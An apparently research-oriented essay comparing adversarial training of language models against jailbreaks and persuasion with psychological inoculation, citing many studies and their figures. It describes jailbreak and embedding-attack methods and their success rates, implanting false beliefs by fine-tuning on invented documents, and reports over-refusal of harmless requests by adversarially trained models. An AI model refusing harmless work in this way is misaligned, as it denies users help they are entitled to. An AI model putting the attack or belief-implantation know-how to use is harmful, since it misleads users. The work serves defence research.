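Suppose the wanted reply is "yes, brush after every meal", shortened to the single token "yes", and *A* contains three attacks. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after an attack about the cost of toothpaste, 0.6 after one about damaged gums and 0.05 after the one about enamel. The losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 3.00.

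The search therefore returns the enamel attack. The engineer pairs the attacked prompt with "yes", and the software takes a small step against the gradient, which might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.08. The round then repeats. Once "yes" has a probability above 0.6 after the enamel attack, the attack about gums becomes the worst one, and the search returns that instead.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. In each round, they added a batch of 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

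### Searching for attacks on text

Adversarial examples are slower to find for text than for images. An engineer can change a pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient towards an image the model is more likely to get wrong, but words have no values in between, so a search has to try out replacements. Most research on adversarial training in language models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it normally refuses. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of jailbreaks and defences, reports that a leading search method took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion weights.

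HarmBench's defence, R2D2, saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step, it improves eight of them against the current model instead of starting from scratch. The attack method used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, then one of the most robust open models.

A method that takes less computation attacks the model with altered numbers instead of words. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be changed by any amount. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) shifted the embeddings of a harmful request for ten steps, within a fixed distance, to make a harmful reply more likely. Nobody could type such an attack, because the shifted embeddings need not match any word. Training on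 these attacks still made models more resistant to attacks made of words, and it took about 299 times less computation than R2D2. The same fine-tuning without attacks gave no added protection. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a much simplified model to offer a mathematical explanation of why the protection extends to attacks made of words.

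Latent adversarial training, used in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), applies the shifts later, to the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass on as they process a text. In all three methods, the engineer has to limit the attack, for example by capping the length of the added text or the size of the shift, and that limit defines *A*.

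### The output that training rewards

Xhonneux and colleagues' basic loss has three parts:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus a)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x\oplus a)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The "toward" part falls as the safe reply *y* becomes more probable, and the "away" part falls as the harmful reply *ŷ* becomes less probable. The "utility" part uses ordinary prompts $x_u$ and good replies $y_u$ to keep the model useful. This method only approximates the min-max objective, because the search selects the attack that makes *ŷ* most likely, which may not be the one that makes *y* least likely.

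The ordinary data matter a great deal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, ran one iteration of their method on a Llama model with and without ordinary data. The model answered 75.6% of a set of safe prompts when the data were included and none when they were left out.

R2D2 used a fixed refusal as the safe reply, as did Xhonneux and colleagues, whose refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that." Akhondzadeh and colleagues examined what a model learns from a fixed target, using a Qwen model trained with a similar method called DAT. They sampled 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, and 99.66% were word for word the same. DAT had made the model's usual refusal more probable and refusals in other words far less probable, so the model had learned one particular wording more than it had learned to refuse in general.

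They then forced the model to begin its reply with the opening words of a harmful answer. After eight forced tokens, the model no longer refused outright; it sometimes complied, but mostly it stopped or produced repetitive nonsense. A loss on a fixed refusal covers only the tokens of that refusal, so it doesn't specify what the model should do once a harmful answer has begun.

In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, the model writes its own reply under attack. A frozen copy, which receives the request without the attack, supplies a probability for every possible next token at each point in that reply. Training moves the attacked model towards those probabilities, even after it has begun to give harmful help. After the same forced openings, their model still refused in a substantial share of cases. They also trained on different attacks from DAT's, so the training target may not explain the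 whole difference.

### Training against an attacking model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the engineer doesn't have to supply the desired replies. Two recent methods use reinforcement learning to train a defender against an attacking model that keeps learning.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The defender loses points for helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Half the starting requests are harmless, so the defender can't do well by refusing everything.

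Liu and colleagues prove that if neither side can improve further, the judge rates every reply by the defender as safe. Actual training stops well short of that point. In one test of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after training against the changing attacker. In another test, the rates after the two kinds of training were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

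*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses separate attacker and defender models in a game that is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Here, the attacker scores when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. On harmful requests, the judge rates a reply that offers safe information on a related subject above a bare refusal.

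### Attacks absent from training

R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2, compared with 10% against a similar model trained with their own method.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested a wider range. They are the researchers behind DAT, which trains on embedding shifts as well as on varied natural prompts from a second language model. That model works backwards, starting from a harmful answer and filling in requests that could have led to it. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B:

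| Attack | No defence | Trained on embedding shifts | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string added to the request | 39% | 4% | 8% |
| Rewriting by another model | 30% | 13% | 8% |
| Many random variations | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request, asked repeatedly | 33% | 0% | 2% |
| Varied natural prompts | 98% | 88% | 32% |
| Any of these | 100% | 88% | 36% |

Training on embedding shifts protected the model against four unseen kinds of word-based attack but barely helped against the varied natural prompts. *MixAT* (2025) widened *A* by combining embedding shifts with word-based attacks, but Hu and colleagues found that natural prompts still succeeded on 77% of requests. They attribute this to training on small changes around a fixed list of requests, which leaves out most of the ways people could phrase them. DAT did better, but it had trained on natural prompts of the same kind.

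These figures also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Hu and colleagues reported an overall failure rate of 18% for DAT on the Qwen model. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released model, the rate was 44%, mostly because their version of the rewriting attack succeeded on 35% of requests instead of none. Their own method reduced the overall rate to 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama. But they trained the models on the same types of attack they used in the test, so the results show that the protection extends to new requests, but don't show whether it extends to new types of attack.

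A simple change to the attack can defeat adversarial training. Howe and colleagues trained models on meaningless strings placed at the end of a text. Larger models kept most of their protection when the string came 90% of the way through the text, but no model of any size was reliably protected when it came at the beginning.

A test by Liu and colleagues, in which an attacking model plans a conversation over several turns, may be the most relevant to persuasion. Self-play training reduced the attacker's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 76% to 66%, but about halved the success rate of attacks that rewrite a single message, from 21.8% to 10.8%. A defence that works against single messages may therefore be much less effective against an argument made over several turns.

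### Model size

Larger models do not automatically resist attacks better. *HarmBench* found no link between robustness and size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models take more computation to attack but are not correspondingly more resistant, and that the benefit of size varies with the type of attack.

Model size affects robustness more once adversarial training begins. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, which covered models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. At every size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training by less than doubling the attack effort. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually take less effort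 than attack, but that prediction extrapolates from text classifiers much smaller than today's leading models.

### The cost in false refusals

Adversarially trained models often refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one such model, R2D2, refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please". It also answered a polite request for instructions on building a bomb. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. This is pattern-matched refusal, in which a message's surface features trigger refusal regardless of what the message asks for.

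Newer methods also make models refuse safe prompts. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, some of which use words such as "kill" in a harmless sense. The Qwen model answered 84.0% of them before training, 50.0% after DAT and 31.2% after Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method. The latter method raised refusals of prompts with ambiguous words from 8% to 68% but hardly changed the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test, which went from 78.9% to 78.2%. An engineer who checked only that test would have missed the increase in refusals.

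A model can resist every attack in a test and still have the same fault. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gave the most successful attacks more weight in the loss. One version reduced the average success of attacks on Llama 3 8B to zero, but the model scored only 65% on 40 simple harmless requests. With another version, attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time, and the model was about as useful as one given ordinary adversarial training.

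Reinforcement learning has done better at avoiding false refusals, probably because it penalises them directly. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, latent adversarial training cut the share of safe XSTest prompts answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. With their reinforcement learning method, it was about 95%. But their model still gave harmful replies to 21.4% of the disguised requests, down from 67.5%, whereas latent adversarial training almost eliminated such replies.

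### Inoculation in the same notation

Inoculation needs only small changes to the formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;a\sim W}\Big[L\big(\theta,\;w\oplus x\oplus a,\;r(a)\big)\Big]$$

*W* is a fixed set of weakened attacks, written before training starts. The loss is an average over *W* because nobody searches for the worst attack. The target *r*(*a*) is a refutation of attack *a*, and *w* is an optional warning placed before the prompt. In the toothbrushing case, *a* is one sentence about enamel, *r*(*a*) is the explanation about saliva, and *w* might be "Someone may try to talk you out of this."

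The match with McGuire's experiments is not exact. Most of his students read a refutation, while this loss trains the model to write one. But the formula shows that inoculation and adversarial training are different settings of the same three choices:

| Choice | Usual adversarial training | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The most damaging one the search can find, updated as the model changes | A weakened one from a fixed set |
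| Training target | A refusal or the correct answer | A refutation of the attack |
| Warning | None | Optional |

Engineers can also combine these settings. Paulus and colleagues search for strong attacks but reward more than a bare refusal. To produce better targets for their Llama model, Akhondzadeh and colleagues told the frozen copy that the request was harmful and must be refused. They never showed this instruction to the model they were training.

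If *A* includes every attack in *W*, and both methods use the same target and warning, the average loss over *W* cannot exceed the worst loss over *A*. A model that withstands the worst attack in *A* therefore already does well on everything in the inoculation set. Training on weak attacks could outperform adversarial training only if it protected better against attacks outside *A*, or if real searches failed to find the worst attack in *A*.

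The choice of target also affects how much training on weak attacks changes the model. When the target is a single token with probability *p*, the gradient pushes up that token's raw score, from which the software calculates the probability, with a strength of 1 − *p*. In the earlier example, this strength is 0.95 for the enamel attack but 0.10 for the toothpaste attack, which the model already resists. Training on weak attacks with "yes" as the target would therefore change the weights little. Training with a refutation as the target could still change them a lot, because the model may give the explanation about saliva a low probability even if it gives "yes" a high one.

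Even for attacks alone, results conflict on how much it helps to train on strong ones. Hu and colleagues trained one model on natural prompts likely to produce harmful answers and another on prompts that failed even against an undefended model. When both were equally willing to answer safe requests, the first withstood natural-prompt attacks on 78% of harmful requests and the second on 39%. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts only selected parts of a model, rejected 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests and 96.58% after training on jailbreaks as well. The importance of strong attacks may depend on which parts of the model are trained and which attacks are used to test it.

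## Whether weak and strong attacks teach different things

Psychologists weaken the attack because they can't control what a person concludes from it, and a full-strength attack might persuade the person they are trying to protect. In McGuire and Papageorgis's first experiment, the full attack lowered undefended beliefs by about six points. Using that attack as the treatment could have done much of this damage before the test began, and a refutation might not have undone all of it. According to inoculation theory, the attack can also be too weak, because a student who sees nothing to worry about has no motive to prepare.

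### Why a strong attack can't win a training example

Supervised fine-tuning removes this danger. Suppose the enamel attack is so persuasive that the model would concede 999 times in 1,000. The model trains on "yes", the reply the engineer chose, rather than a reply it generated. A stronger attack makes the loss larger, but training still makes "yes" more probable.

The main human reason for weakening attacks therefore doesn't carry over to training with a fixed, correct target.

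### How much a weak attack can teach

Weak attacks also start with a handicap, because a model has little left to learn from an attack it already resists. To see how large the handicap is, let *z* stand for the raw scores, or logits, behind the model's probabilities. The probability of "yes" and the loss are:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad L = -\log p = -z_{\text{yes}} + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

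The slope of the loss with respect to the score for "yes" is then:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{yes}}} = p - 1$$

Training moves against the slope of the loss, so it pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes". If *p* is still 0.95 after a weak attack, the strength is 0.05. A strong attack that lowers *p* to 0.10 raises the strength to 0.90, eighteen times as much.

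Training on weak attacks need not take eighteen times as long, because many engineers use an optimiser such as Adam, which enlarges the steps when gradients are consistently small. But in a training set that mixes the two kinds of attack, the strong ones will account for most of each step.

The comparison changes when the target is a refutation. Suppose the engineer wants the reply "Yes, saliva rehardens enamel", and treat each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented, and they assume that the attack's strength affects only the first word:

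| Word | Probability after weak attack | Push | Probability after strong attack | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| saliva | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| rehardens | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| enamel | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.93 | | 2.78 |

The strong attack now gives only about 1.4 times as much push as the weak one, though adding up pushes on different words is a crude measure. The ratio fell because the model was unlikely to mention saliva under either attack, so it has something to learn from both.

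An experiment that compared weak and strong attacks using one-word targets might therefore find a large difference that would mostly disappear if the targets were refutations. A large update also doesn't guarantee useful learning, because the model could memorise the sentence about saliva and be no better prepared for an argument about gums.

### When the model writes its own replies

Reinforcement learning has no fixed target, because the model learns from its own scored replies. Suppose "yes" earns 1 point and a concession earns 0. The expected score is then *p*, and its slope with respect to the score for "yes" is:

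$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_{\text{yes}}} = p(1-p)$$

This push is largest, at 0.25, when the model resists half the time. It falls to about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95 and to 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. In the last case the attack nearly always works, so the model almost never produces a "yes" to reward. The chance of getting any "yes" in eight sampled replies is less than 1%. Supervised training on the same attack would give a push of 0.999.

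So there is a case for milder attacks in reinforcement learning, at least early on, but the reason differs from the psychologist's. An overwhelming attack is a problem because it leaves the model with nothing to learn from, not because it persuades the model during training.

The psychologist's worry would apply more directly if the attack also fooled the judge. A judge model that accepted the enamel argument would give the concession a high score, and training would make conceding more likely. This could happen, because *Jagged Judges* found that leading models reversed many of their verdicts when challenged. An engineer can avoid the problem by giving the judge the correct answer, but that is harder for questions with no agreed answer.

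### When the model absorbs the attack

A model can also learn false claims from the text it trains on. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models used claims like this in practical tasks and mostly defended them through four turns of debate with another model. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile.

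Those documents contained no refutation, and the model was learning to write the false claims itself. In fine-tuning, the attack is usually in the user's message and the loss covers only the reply. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of what the loss covers, using invented chats in which the assistant asserted the false claim. Leaving the user's turns out of the loss weakened the model's belief in the claim, while including them made the chats as effective as the documents. An engineer who trains on persuasive messages should therefore leave them out of the loss, because including them trains the model to write them.

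The amount of text matters too. The false beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single claim, or roughly one to five million tokens. A few hundred attacks spread over many subjects fall far short of that.

Making an attack less convincing to a person might not make it safer to train on. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the choice of sources made little difference to what the model came to believe. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered more. If an engineer weakened an attack by removing its expert sources but repeated its claim in thousands of documents, the model might absorb the claim anyway.

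Under pushback, models give up a false claim more easily when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from training on documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), this was true even of models specially trained to believe whatever facts their prompt supplied.

### Milder attacks in adversarial training

Engineers had their own reasons for trying weaker attacks. Standard adversarial training on images used an attack that alters the picture in a series of small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's loss. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) argued in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* that starting with the strongest version made a classifier overfit to that attack. They began with unaltered pictures and added a step to the attack whenever the classifier stopped improving.

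This basic curriculum saved a lot of training time but didn't make the classifier more robust. As the attacks got stronger, the classifier got worse at handling the weaker ones. Cai and colleagues fixed this by including attacks of every strength used so far in each batch. They also reduced the number of possible pixel values, because the classifier might otherwise fail against attacks stronger than any it had trained on. They reported that with both additions, accuracy under the worst attack they tried rose from 46.18% to 69.27% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

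A later evaluation was much less favourable. It appears in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), alongside results for their own method, "friendly" adversarial training. Friendly training stops the search soon after the picture fools the classifier, instead of continuing to the worst picture it can find. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10:

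| Training | Ordinary pictures | Pictures under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% |
| Friendly, smaller changes allowed | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly, larger changes allowed | 87.00% | 49.86% |

Friendly training matched or beat the standard method under attack, and with smaller changes to the pictures it was also more accurate on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that the network can represent the worst-case picture of a cat much as it represents pictures of dogs. Forcing the classifier to call that picture a cat then makes the two classes harder to separate.

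Persuasion may have an equivalent. The strongest case against toothbrushing might include a detailed report of a large clinical trial, perhaps an invented one. A sensible reader who couldn't check the report should become less sure that toothbrushing is good for them. A model trained to answer "yes" regardless would learn to ignore evidence. This would be a reason to leave the strongest attacks out of training, even though they can't change the target answer.

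But friendly attacks are the mildest ones that still succeed, whereas a weak attack in McGuire's sense is meant to fail. The method uses a failed attack only when it can't find a successful one, and then it picks the strongest. With two possible answers, an attack that barely succeeds leaves the right answer with a probability just under 0.5, so it still gives a push of more than 0.5.

The strength of an attack is also hard to measure. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, criticises both curriculum and friendly training for lacking a quantitative measure of strength. Persuasive messages have no natural unit of strength like the number of search steps. The obvious substitute is a message's success rate, but this depends on the model and changes as the model trains.

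For jailbreaks made of meaningless strings, length provides a rough measure. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five language models against strings of various fixed lengths. Training on strings of 20 tokens cut the success of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. For a much simplified model, they also proved a bound on the error under attack that depends on this ratio:

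$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

Here *M* is the length of the attack string. If an attacker makes the string four times as long, the engineer only has to double the length used in training to keep the ratio the same.

This is good evidence that training on weaker attacks can protect against stronger ones. Longer training strings would lower the ratio further, so this evidence doesn't favour weak attacks over strong ones. Short strings are attractive because they take less memory and time to find. Fu and colleagues searched for the most damaging string at each length, so even their short attacks were as strong as the search could make them.

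### Training on attacks that had succeeded

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of adversarial training against persuasion. They had GPT-4o write messages arguing for the wrong answer to yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. The messages used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, sometimes with an added tactic such as an appeal to authority or a polite tone. They measured a model's robustness as the share of its initially correct answers that it kept through four messages.

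The dataset contains 9,497 cases, across six models, in which a model started with the right answer and then gave it up. Each model's 400 training examples and 100 test examples were sampled from its own failures, with no question appearing in both sets. Separate samples were drawn for a variant of the test in which the model also had to state its confidence.

The target reply gave the correct answer, named the rhetorical tactic, said that rhetoric doesn't change the facts, and repeated the answer. In one example, the question is whether cradle cap, a scalp condition in babies, can cause hair loss, and the message soothingly says it can't. The target reply answers "yes", notes that the message uses "no special persuasive tactics", and dismisses it as rhetoric. It never explains how cradle cap could cause hair loss.

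This reply would fit any message with little change, so it is not a refutation. Most of its words are identical in every example, so the model soon learns to predict them and their gradient shrinks towards zero. After that, the model has little left to learn except the answer and the name of the tactic.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues gave the untrained models an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The table shows robustness:

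| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning worked better than the instruction for three models and worse for the other three, although the difference for the smaller Qwen was tiny. The result for the larger Qwen is the least certain, because Huang and colleagues tested that model after fine-tuning it only on messages without the added tactics, and their tables give different scores for it.

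The Llama results count against the gradient argument. Llama 3.3 70B trained on 400 attacks that had succeeded against it, which should have produced large updates to its weights, but it barely improved. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training, their architecture or the small number of examples may be responsible. They also trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the other models with a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so the training method may partly explain the best result.

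Every training prompt included an instruction to hold firm, which suggests another explanation. The instruction made many of the attacks weaker. GPT-4o-mini already resisted 95.0% of the time when told to, while the smaller Llama did so only 24.5% of the time. The six models rank in the same order for the instruction as for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have mostly strengthened the models' existing tendency to obey the instruction, which was weaker in the Llamas. Six models are too few to establish this, but repeating the training without the instruction would test it.

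Huang and colleagues counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and every message argued for the wrong answer. In this resist-only training, holding firm is always right, so GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% can't show whether it learned to judge arguments or to ignore them.

Some of the arguments were partly right. One sample message says that identical twins can be a boy and a girl and that the medical literature documents such cases. The dataset marks the claim as false, but doctors have recorded a few such pairs, in which one twin had usually lost a sex chromosome early in development. The message explains the biology incorrectly, but a model trained to dismiss such messages as rhetoric would also dismiss a doctor's correct explanation.

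The confidence variant tested an idea from psychology that people hold an attitude more firmly when they express it repeatedly. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question type. Without added tactics, the smaller Qwen's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, but Mistral's on general facts rose from 8.9% to 45.2%. When models had to state their confidence, the plain instruction beat fine-tuning for four of the six models.

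None of this compares weak attacks with strong ones, because every training example came from an attack that had worked. A comparison would require training one copy of a model on messages that had persuaded it and another on messages it had resisted, using the same questions and targets, then testing both on new messages. The nearest result comes from Hu and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, in which training on prompts likely to work gave twice the protection of training on prompts that had failed. Their method trains the model towards a fixed refusal, so the gradient argument implies that stronger prompts should give more protection, though the advantage should be smaller if the targets were refutations.

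### Three meanings of "dose"

Researchers often discuss the dose when they write about vaccinating models, but "dose" can mean the strength of each attack, the number of attacks, or their share of the training text. Suppose an engineer has 400 attacks of 150 tokens each, or 60,000 tokens in all. Their share is 100% if she trains on nothing else, and 5% if she mixes them into training text totaling 1.2 million tokens. The number and strength of the attacks are the same in both cases.

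In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) use "dosage" to mean the share of training tokens, which they vary from 0 to 20%. They warn that too many falsehoods, or unlabelled ones, could teach a model misinformation. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents. Both are measures of quantity, so a finding that 5% works better than 1% doesn't show whether the attacks should be weak.

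Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, fine-tuned models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, again fixing the number and share of false examples. They came closer to varying strength when they put examples in the prompt instead. Examples that a judge model had rejected as not credible or shareable enough worked at least as well as those it had accepted. But most of the accepted examples the researchers checked were true or unverifiable, so this was not a clean comparison of weak and strong falsehoods.

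## Training a model to answer persuasion with refutations

Inoculation trains a model to answer persuasion with a refutation. Researchers have trained models on corrections, refutations and successful debate moves, and so far the mix of examples seems to matter more than the kind of reply.

### Three replies to one attack

Suppose a user raises the enamel argument against brushing after every meal. An engineer could pair that message with any of these replies (the wording is invented):

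| Training target | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I won't be talked out of my answer." |
| Restated belief | "Yes, brush after every meal." |
| Refutation | "Saliva soon hardens the enamel again, so that is only a reason to wait a little. Yes, brush after every meal." |

The refusal fits any argument on any subject, so a model can learn to give it whenever it notices that a user is trying to change its mind, without knowing anything about teeth. To restate the belief, the model has to consider the question but can ignore the argument, so it may learn to say "yes" even to a user with a good reason not to brush, such as a dentist's instructions after gum surgery.

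The refutation demands more, because a reply about saliva suits the enamel argument and few others. To predict the word "saliva", the model has to use what the user wrote. But it could still learn to refute everything. If *x* is the question with the argument, *r* the refutation and *v* the verdict "yes", the loss on the whole reply splits into two parts:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(v \mid x, r)$$

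Once the model has written that saliva solves the problem, the verdict "yes" follows almost automatically, so training mostly teaches the model which refutation to write. If every argument in the training set is wrong, the model has no reason to learn when it shouldn't refute one. Putting the verdict first doesn't help, because the model then commits to an answer before writing any reasons.

### Corrections for false claims

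Raza and colleagues based what they call "model immunization" on inoculation theory. They took 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found false, and paired each with a correction. These pairs are simpler than McGuire's passages because they contain a claim instead of an argument for it, and the correction gives the true fact without necessarily explaining where an argument goes wrong.

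They mixed the false claims with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs. The false claims made up 5% of the examples, though not necessarily 5% of the tokens. They fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on this mix, then tested each on 200 false claims that were not in the training data. The average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. The smallest model gained 26.5 percentage points, and the others gained 31.5 each.

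They also varied the share of false claims for Mistral 7B. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge:

| Share of false claims | New false claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

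Most of the gain came by the time corrections reached a 5% share, and general knowledge had slipped by about three points at 20%. Raza and colleagues recommend a share of 5–10%. But they used the untrained model as a baseline rather than one fine-tuned on the truthful pairs alone, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect came from the corrections and how much from fine-tuning in general. The effect of fine-tuning in general can be large. When Kanaan and colleagues trained models only on genuine notices, the models became more likely to act on false ones.

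To test whether the protection extends to other subjects, Raza and colleagues trained a model on health claims alone. It rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims. They don't name the model or report how often it rejected claims on each subject before this training.

If the four models' average untrained rate of 45.8% is a fair substitute for the baseline, the training added about 38 points on health and 19 on the other subjects, so about half the protection carried over. Using the lowest or highest of the four rates instead (41.5% or 51.0%) would put the gain on other subjects between 14 and 24 points.

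Raza and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned the patterns of misinformation, such as emotional language, invented citations and phrases like "some experts believe". But honest writers also cite studies and report what some experts believe. A model that reacted to these patterns would be doing pattern-matched refusal, and would reject many true claims.

The study can't rule out a general increase in suspicion because it didn't test the models on true claims. Every claim in the training set was false, and the truthful examples were questions, so a model could learn when to reject from the format alone. Suppose the untrained models wrongly rejected 10% of true claims. If greater suspicion alone raised their rejection rate for false claims from 45.8% to 76.0%, with no improvement in telling true claims from false ones, then by the signal detection formula they would also reject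 about 32% of true claims.

The average TruthfulQA score rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, which suggests that the models learned something more useful than rejecting every claim. But TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, so suspicion is often an advantage. Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

### Typos, suffixes and content

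Raza and colleagues say that adversarial training solves a different problem. They describe it as protecting a model against changes in the form of an input, such as typos, paraphrases and adversarial suffixes, so the model can still endorse a falsehood written in clean prose. They cite only Mądry and colleagues' work on image classifiers.

Their description fits some defences, including Howe and colleagues' training on meaningless strings. It doesn't fit Hu and colleagues' training on varied natural prompts, and it fits Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning even less, because the attacks there were readable arguments for wrong answers. An engineer could fill the attack set *A* with false claims instead of typos.

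Raza and colleagues also didn't compare their models with adversarially trained ones. A simple comparison would train a model only on the corrections of false claims it endorsed before training. The results might differ, because the untrained models already rejected nearly half the test claims and so probably had little to learn from many of the training claims. The 30-point gain shows that training on corrections works better than no training, but doesn't show how it compares with adversarial training.

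### Refutations and answers as preference pairs

A fairer test of refutations would train a model against actual persuasion and then check whether it could still be corrected. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) did both in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, using 2,246 multiple-choice questions. There were 1,300 questions on professional knowledge in subjects such as law and physics, and 946 on safety, each with one safe option. One safety question was how to open a bank account under a fake identity, and the safe option was to see a financial adviser.

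After the model answered a question, it faced three turns of persuasion, which were misleading if its answer was correct and corrective if it was wrong. After each turn, Tan and colleagues repeated the question outside the conversation and had the model reply with a single letter.

The corrective and misleading messages look alike. Both assert that another option is correct, and most add evidence, logic, an endorsement or an emotional appeal. GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all of this added material. In one example, a Dr Jane Smith endorses the right answer and a Dr John Smith endorses the wrong one, and both experts appear to be invented. This similarity makes it hard for a model to succeed by reacting to tone. The corrective messages also often contain no better evidence than the misleading ones, so the model has to rely on what it already knows.

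Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and made two preference pairs from each turn of persuasion. For the enamel argument, the pairs would look like this:

| Pair | Text the model has seen | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | The question and the enamel argument | The explanation about saliva | The model's original reply, such as a concession |
| Answer | The same text, then the explanation about saliva and the question again | The letter for "yes" | The letter for "no" |

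GPT-4o-mini wrote the refutations from instructions that included the correct answer. The answer pairs are useful because the answer letter a model chooses can contradict its written reply. In one conversation, the untrained Llama agreed in its reply that the answer was Lorenzo de' Medici, then chose the Chinese monk Xuanzang when asked again.

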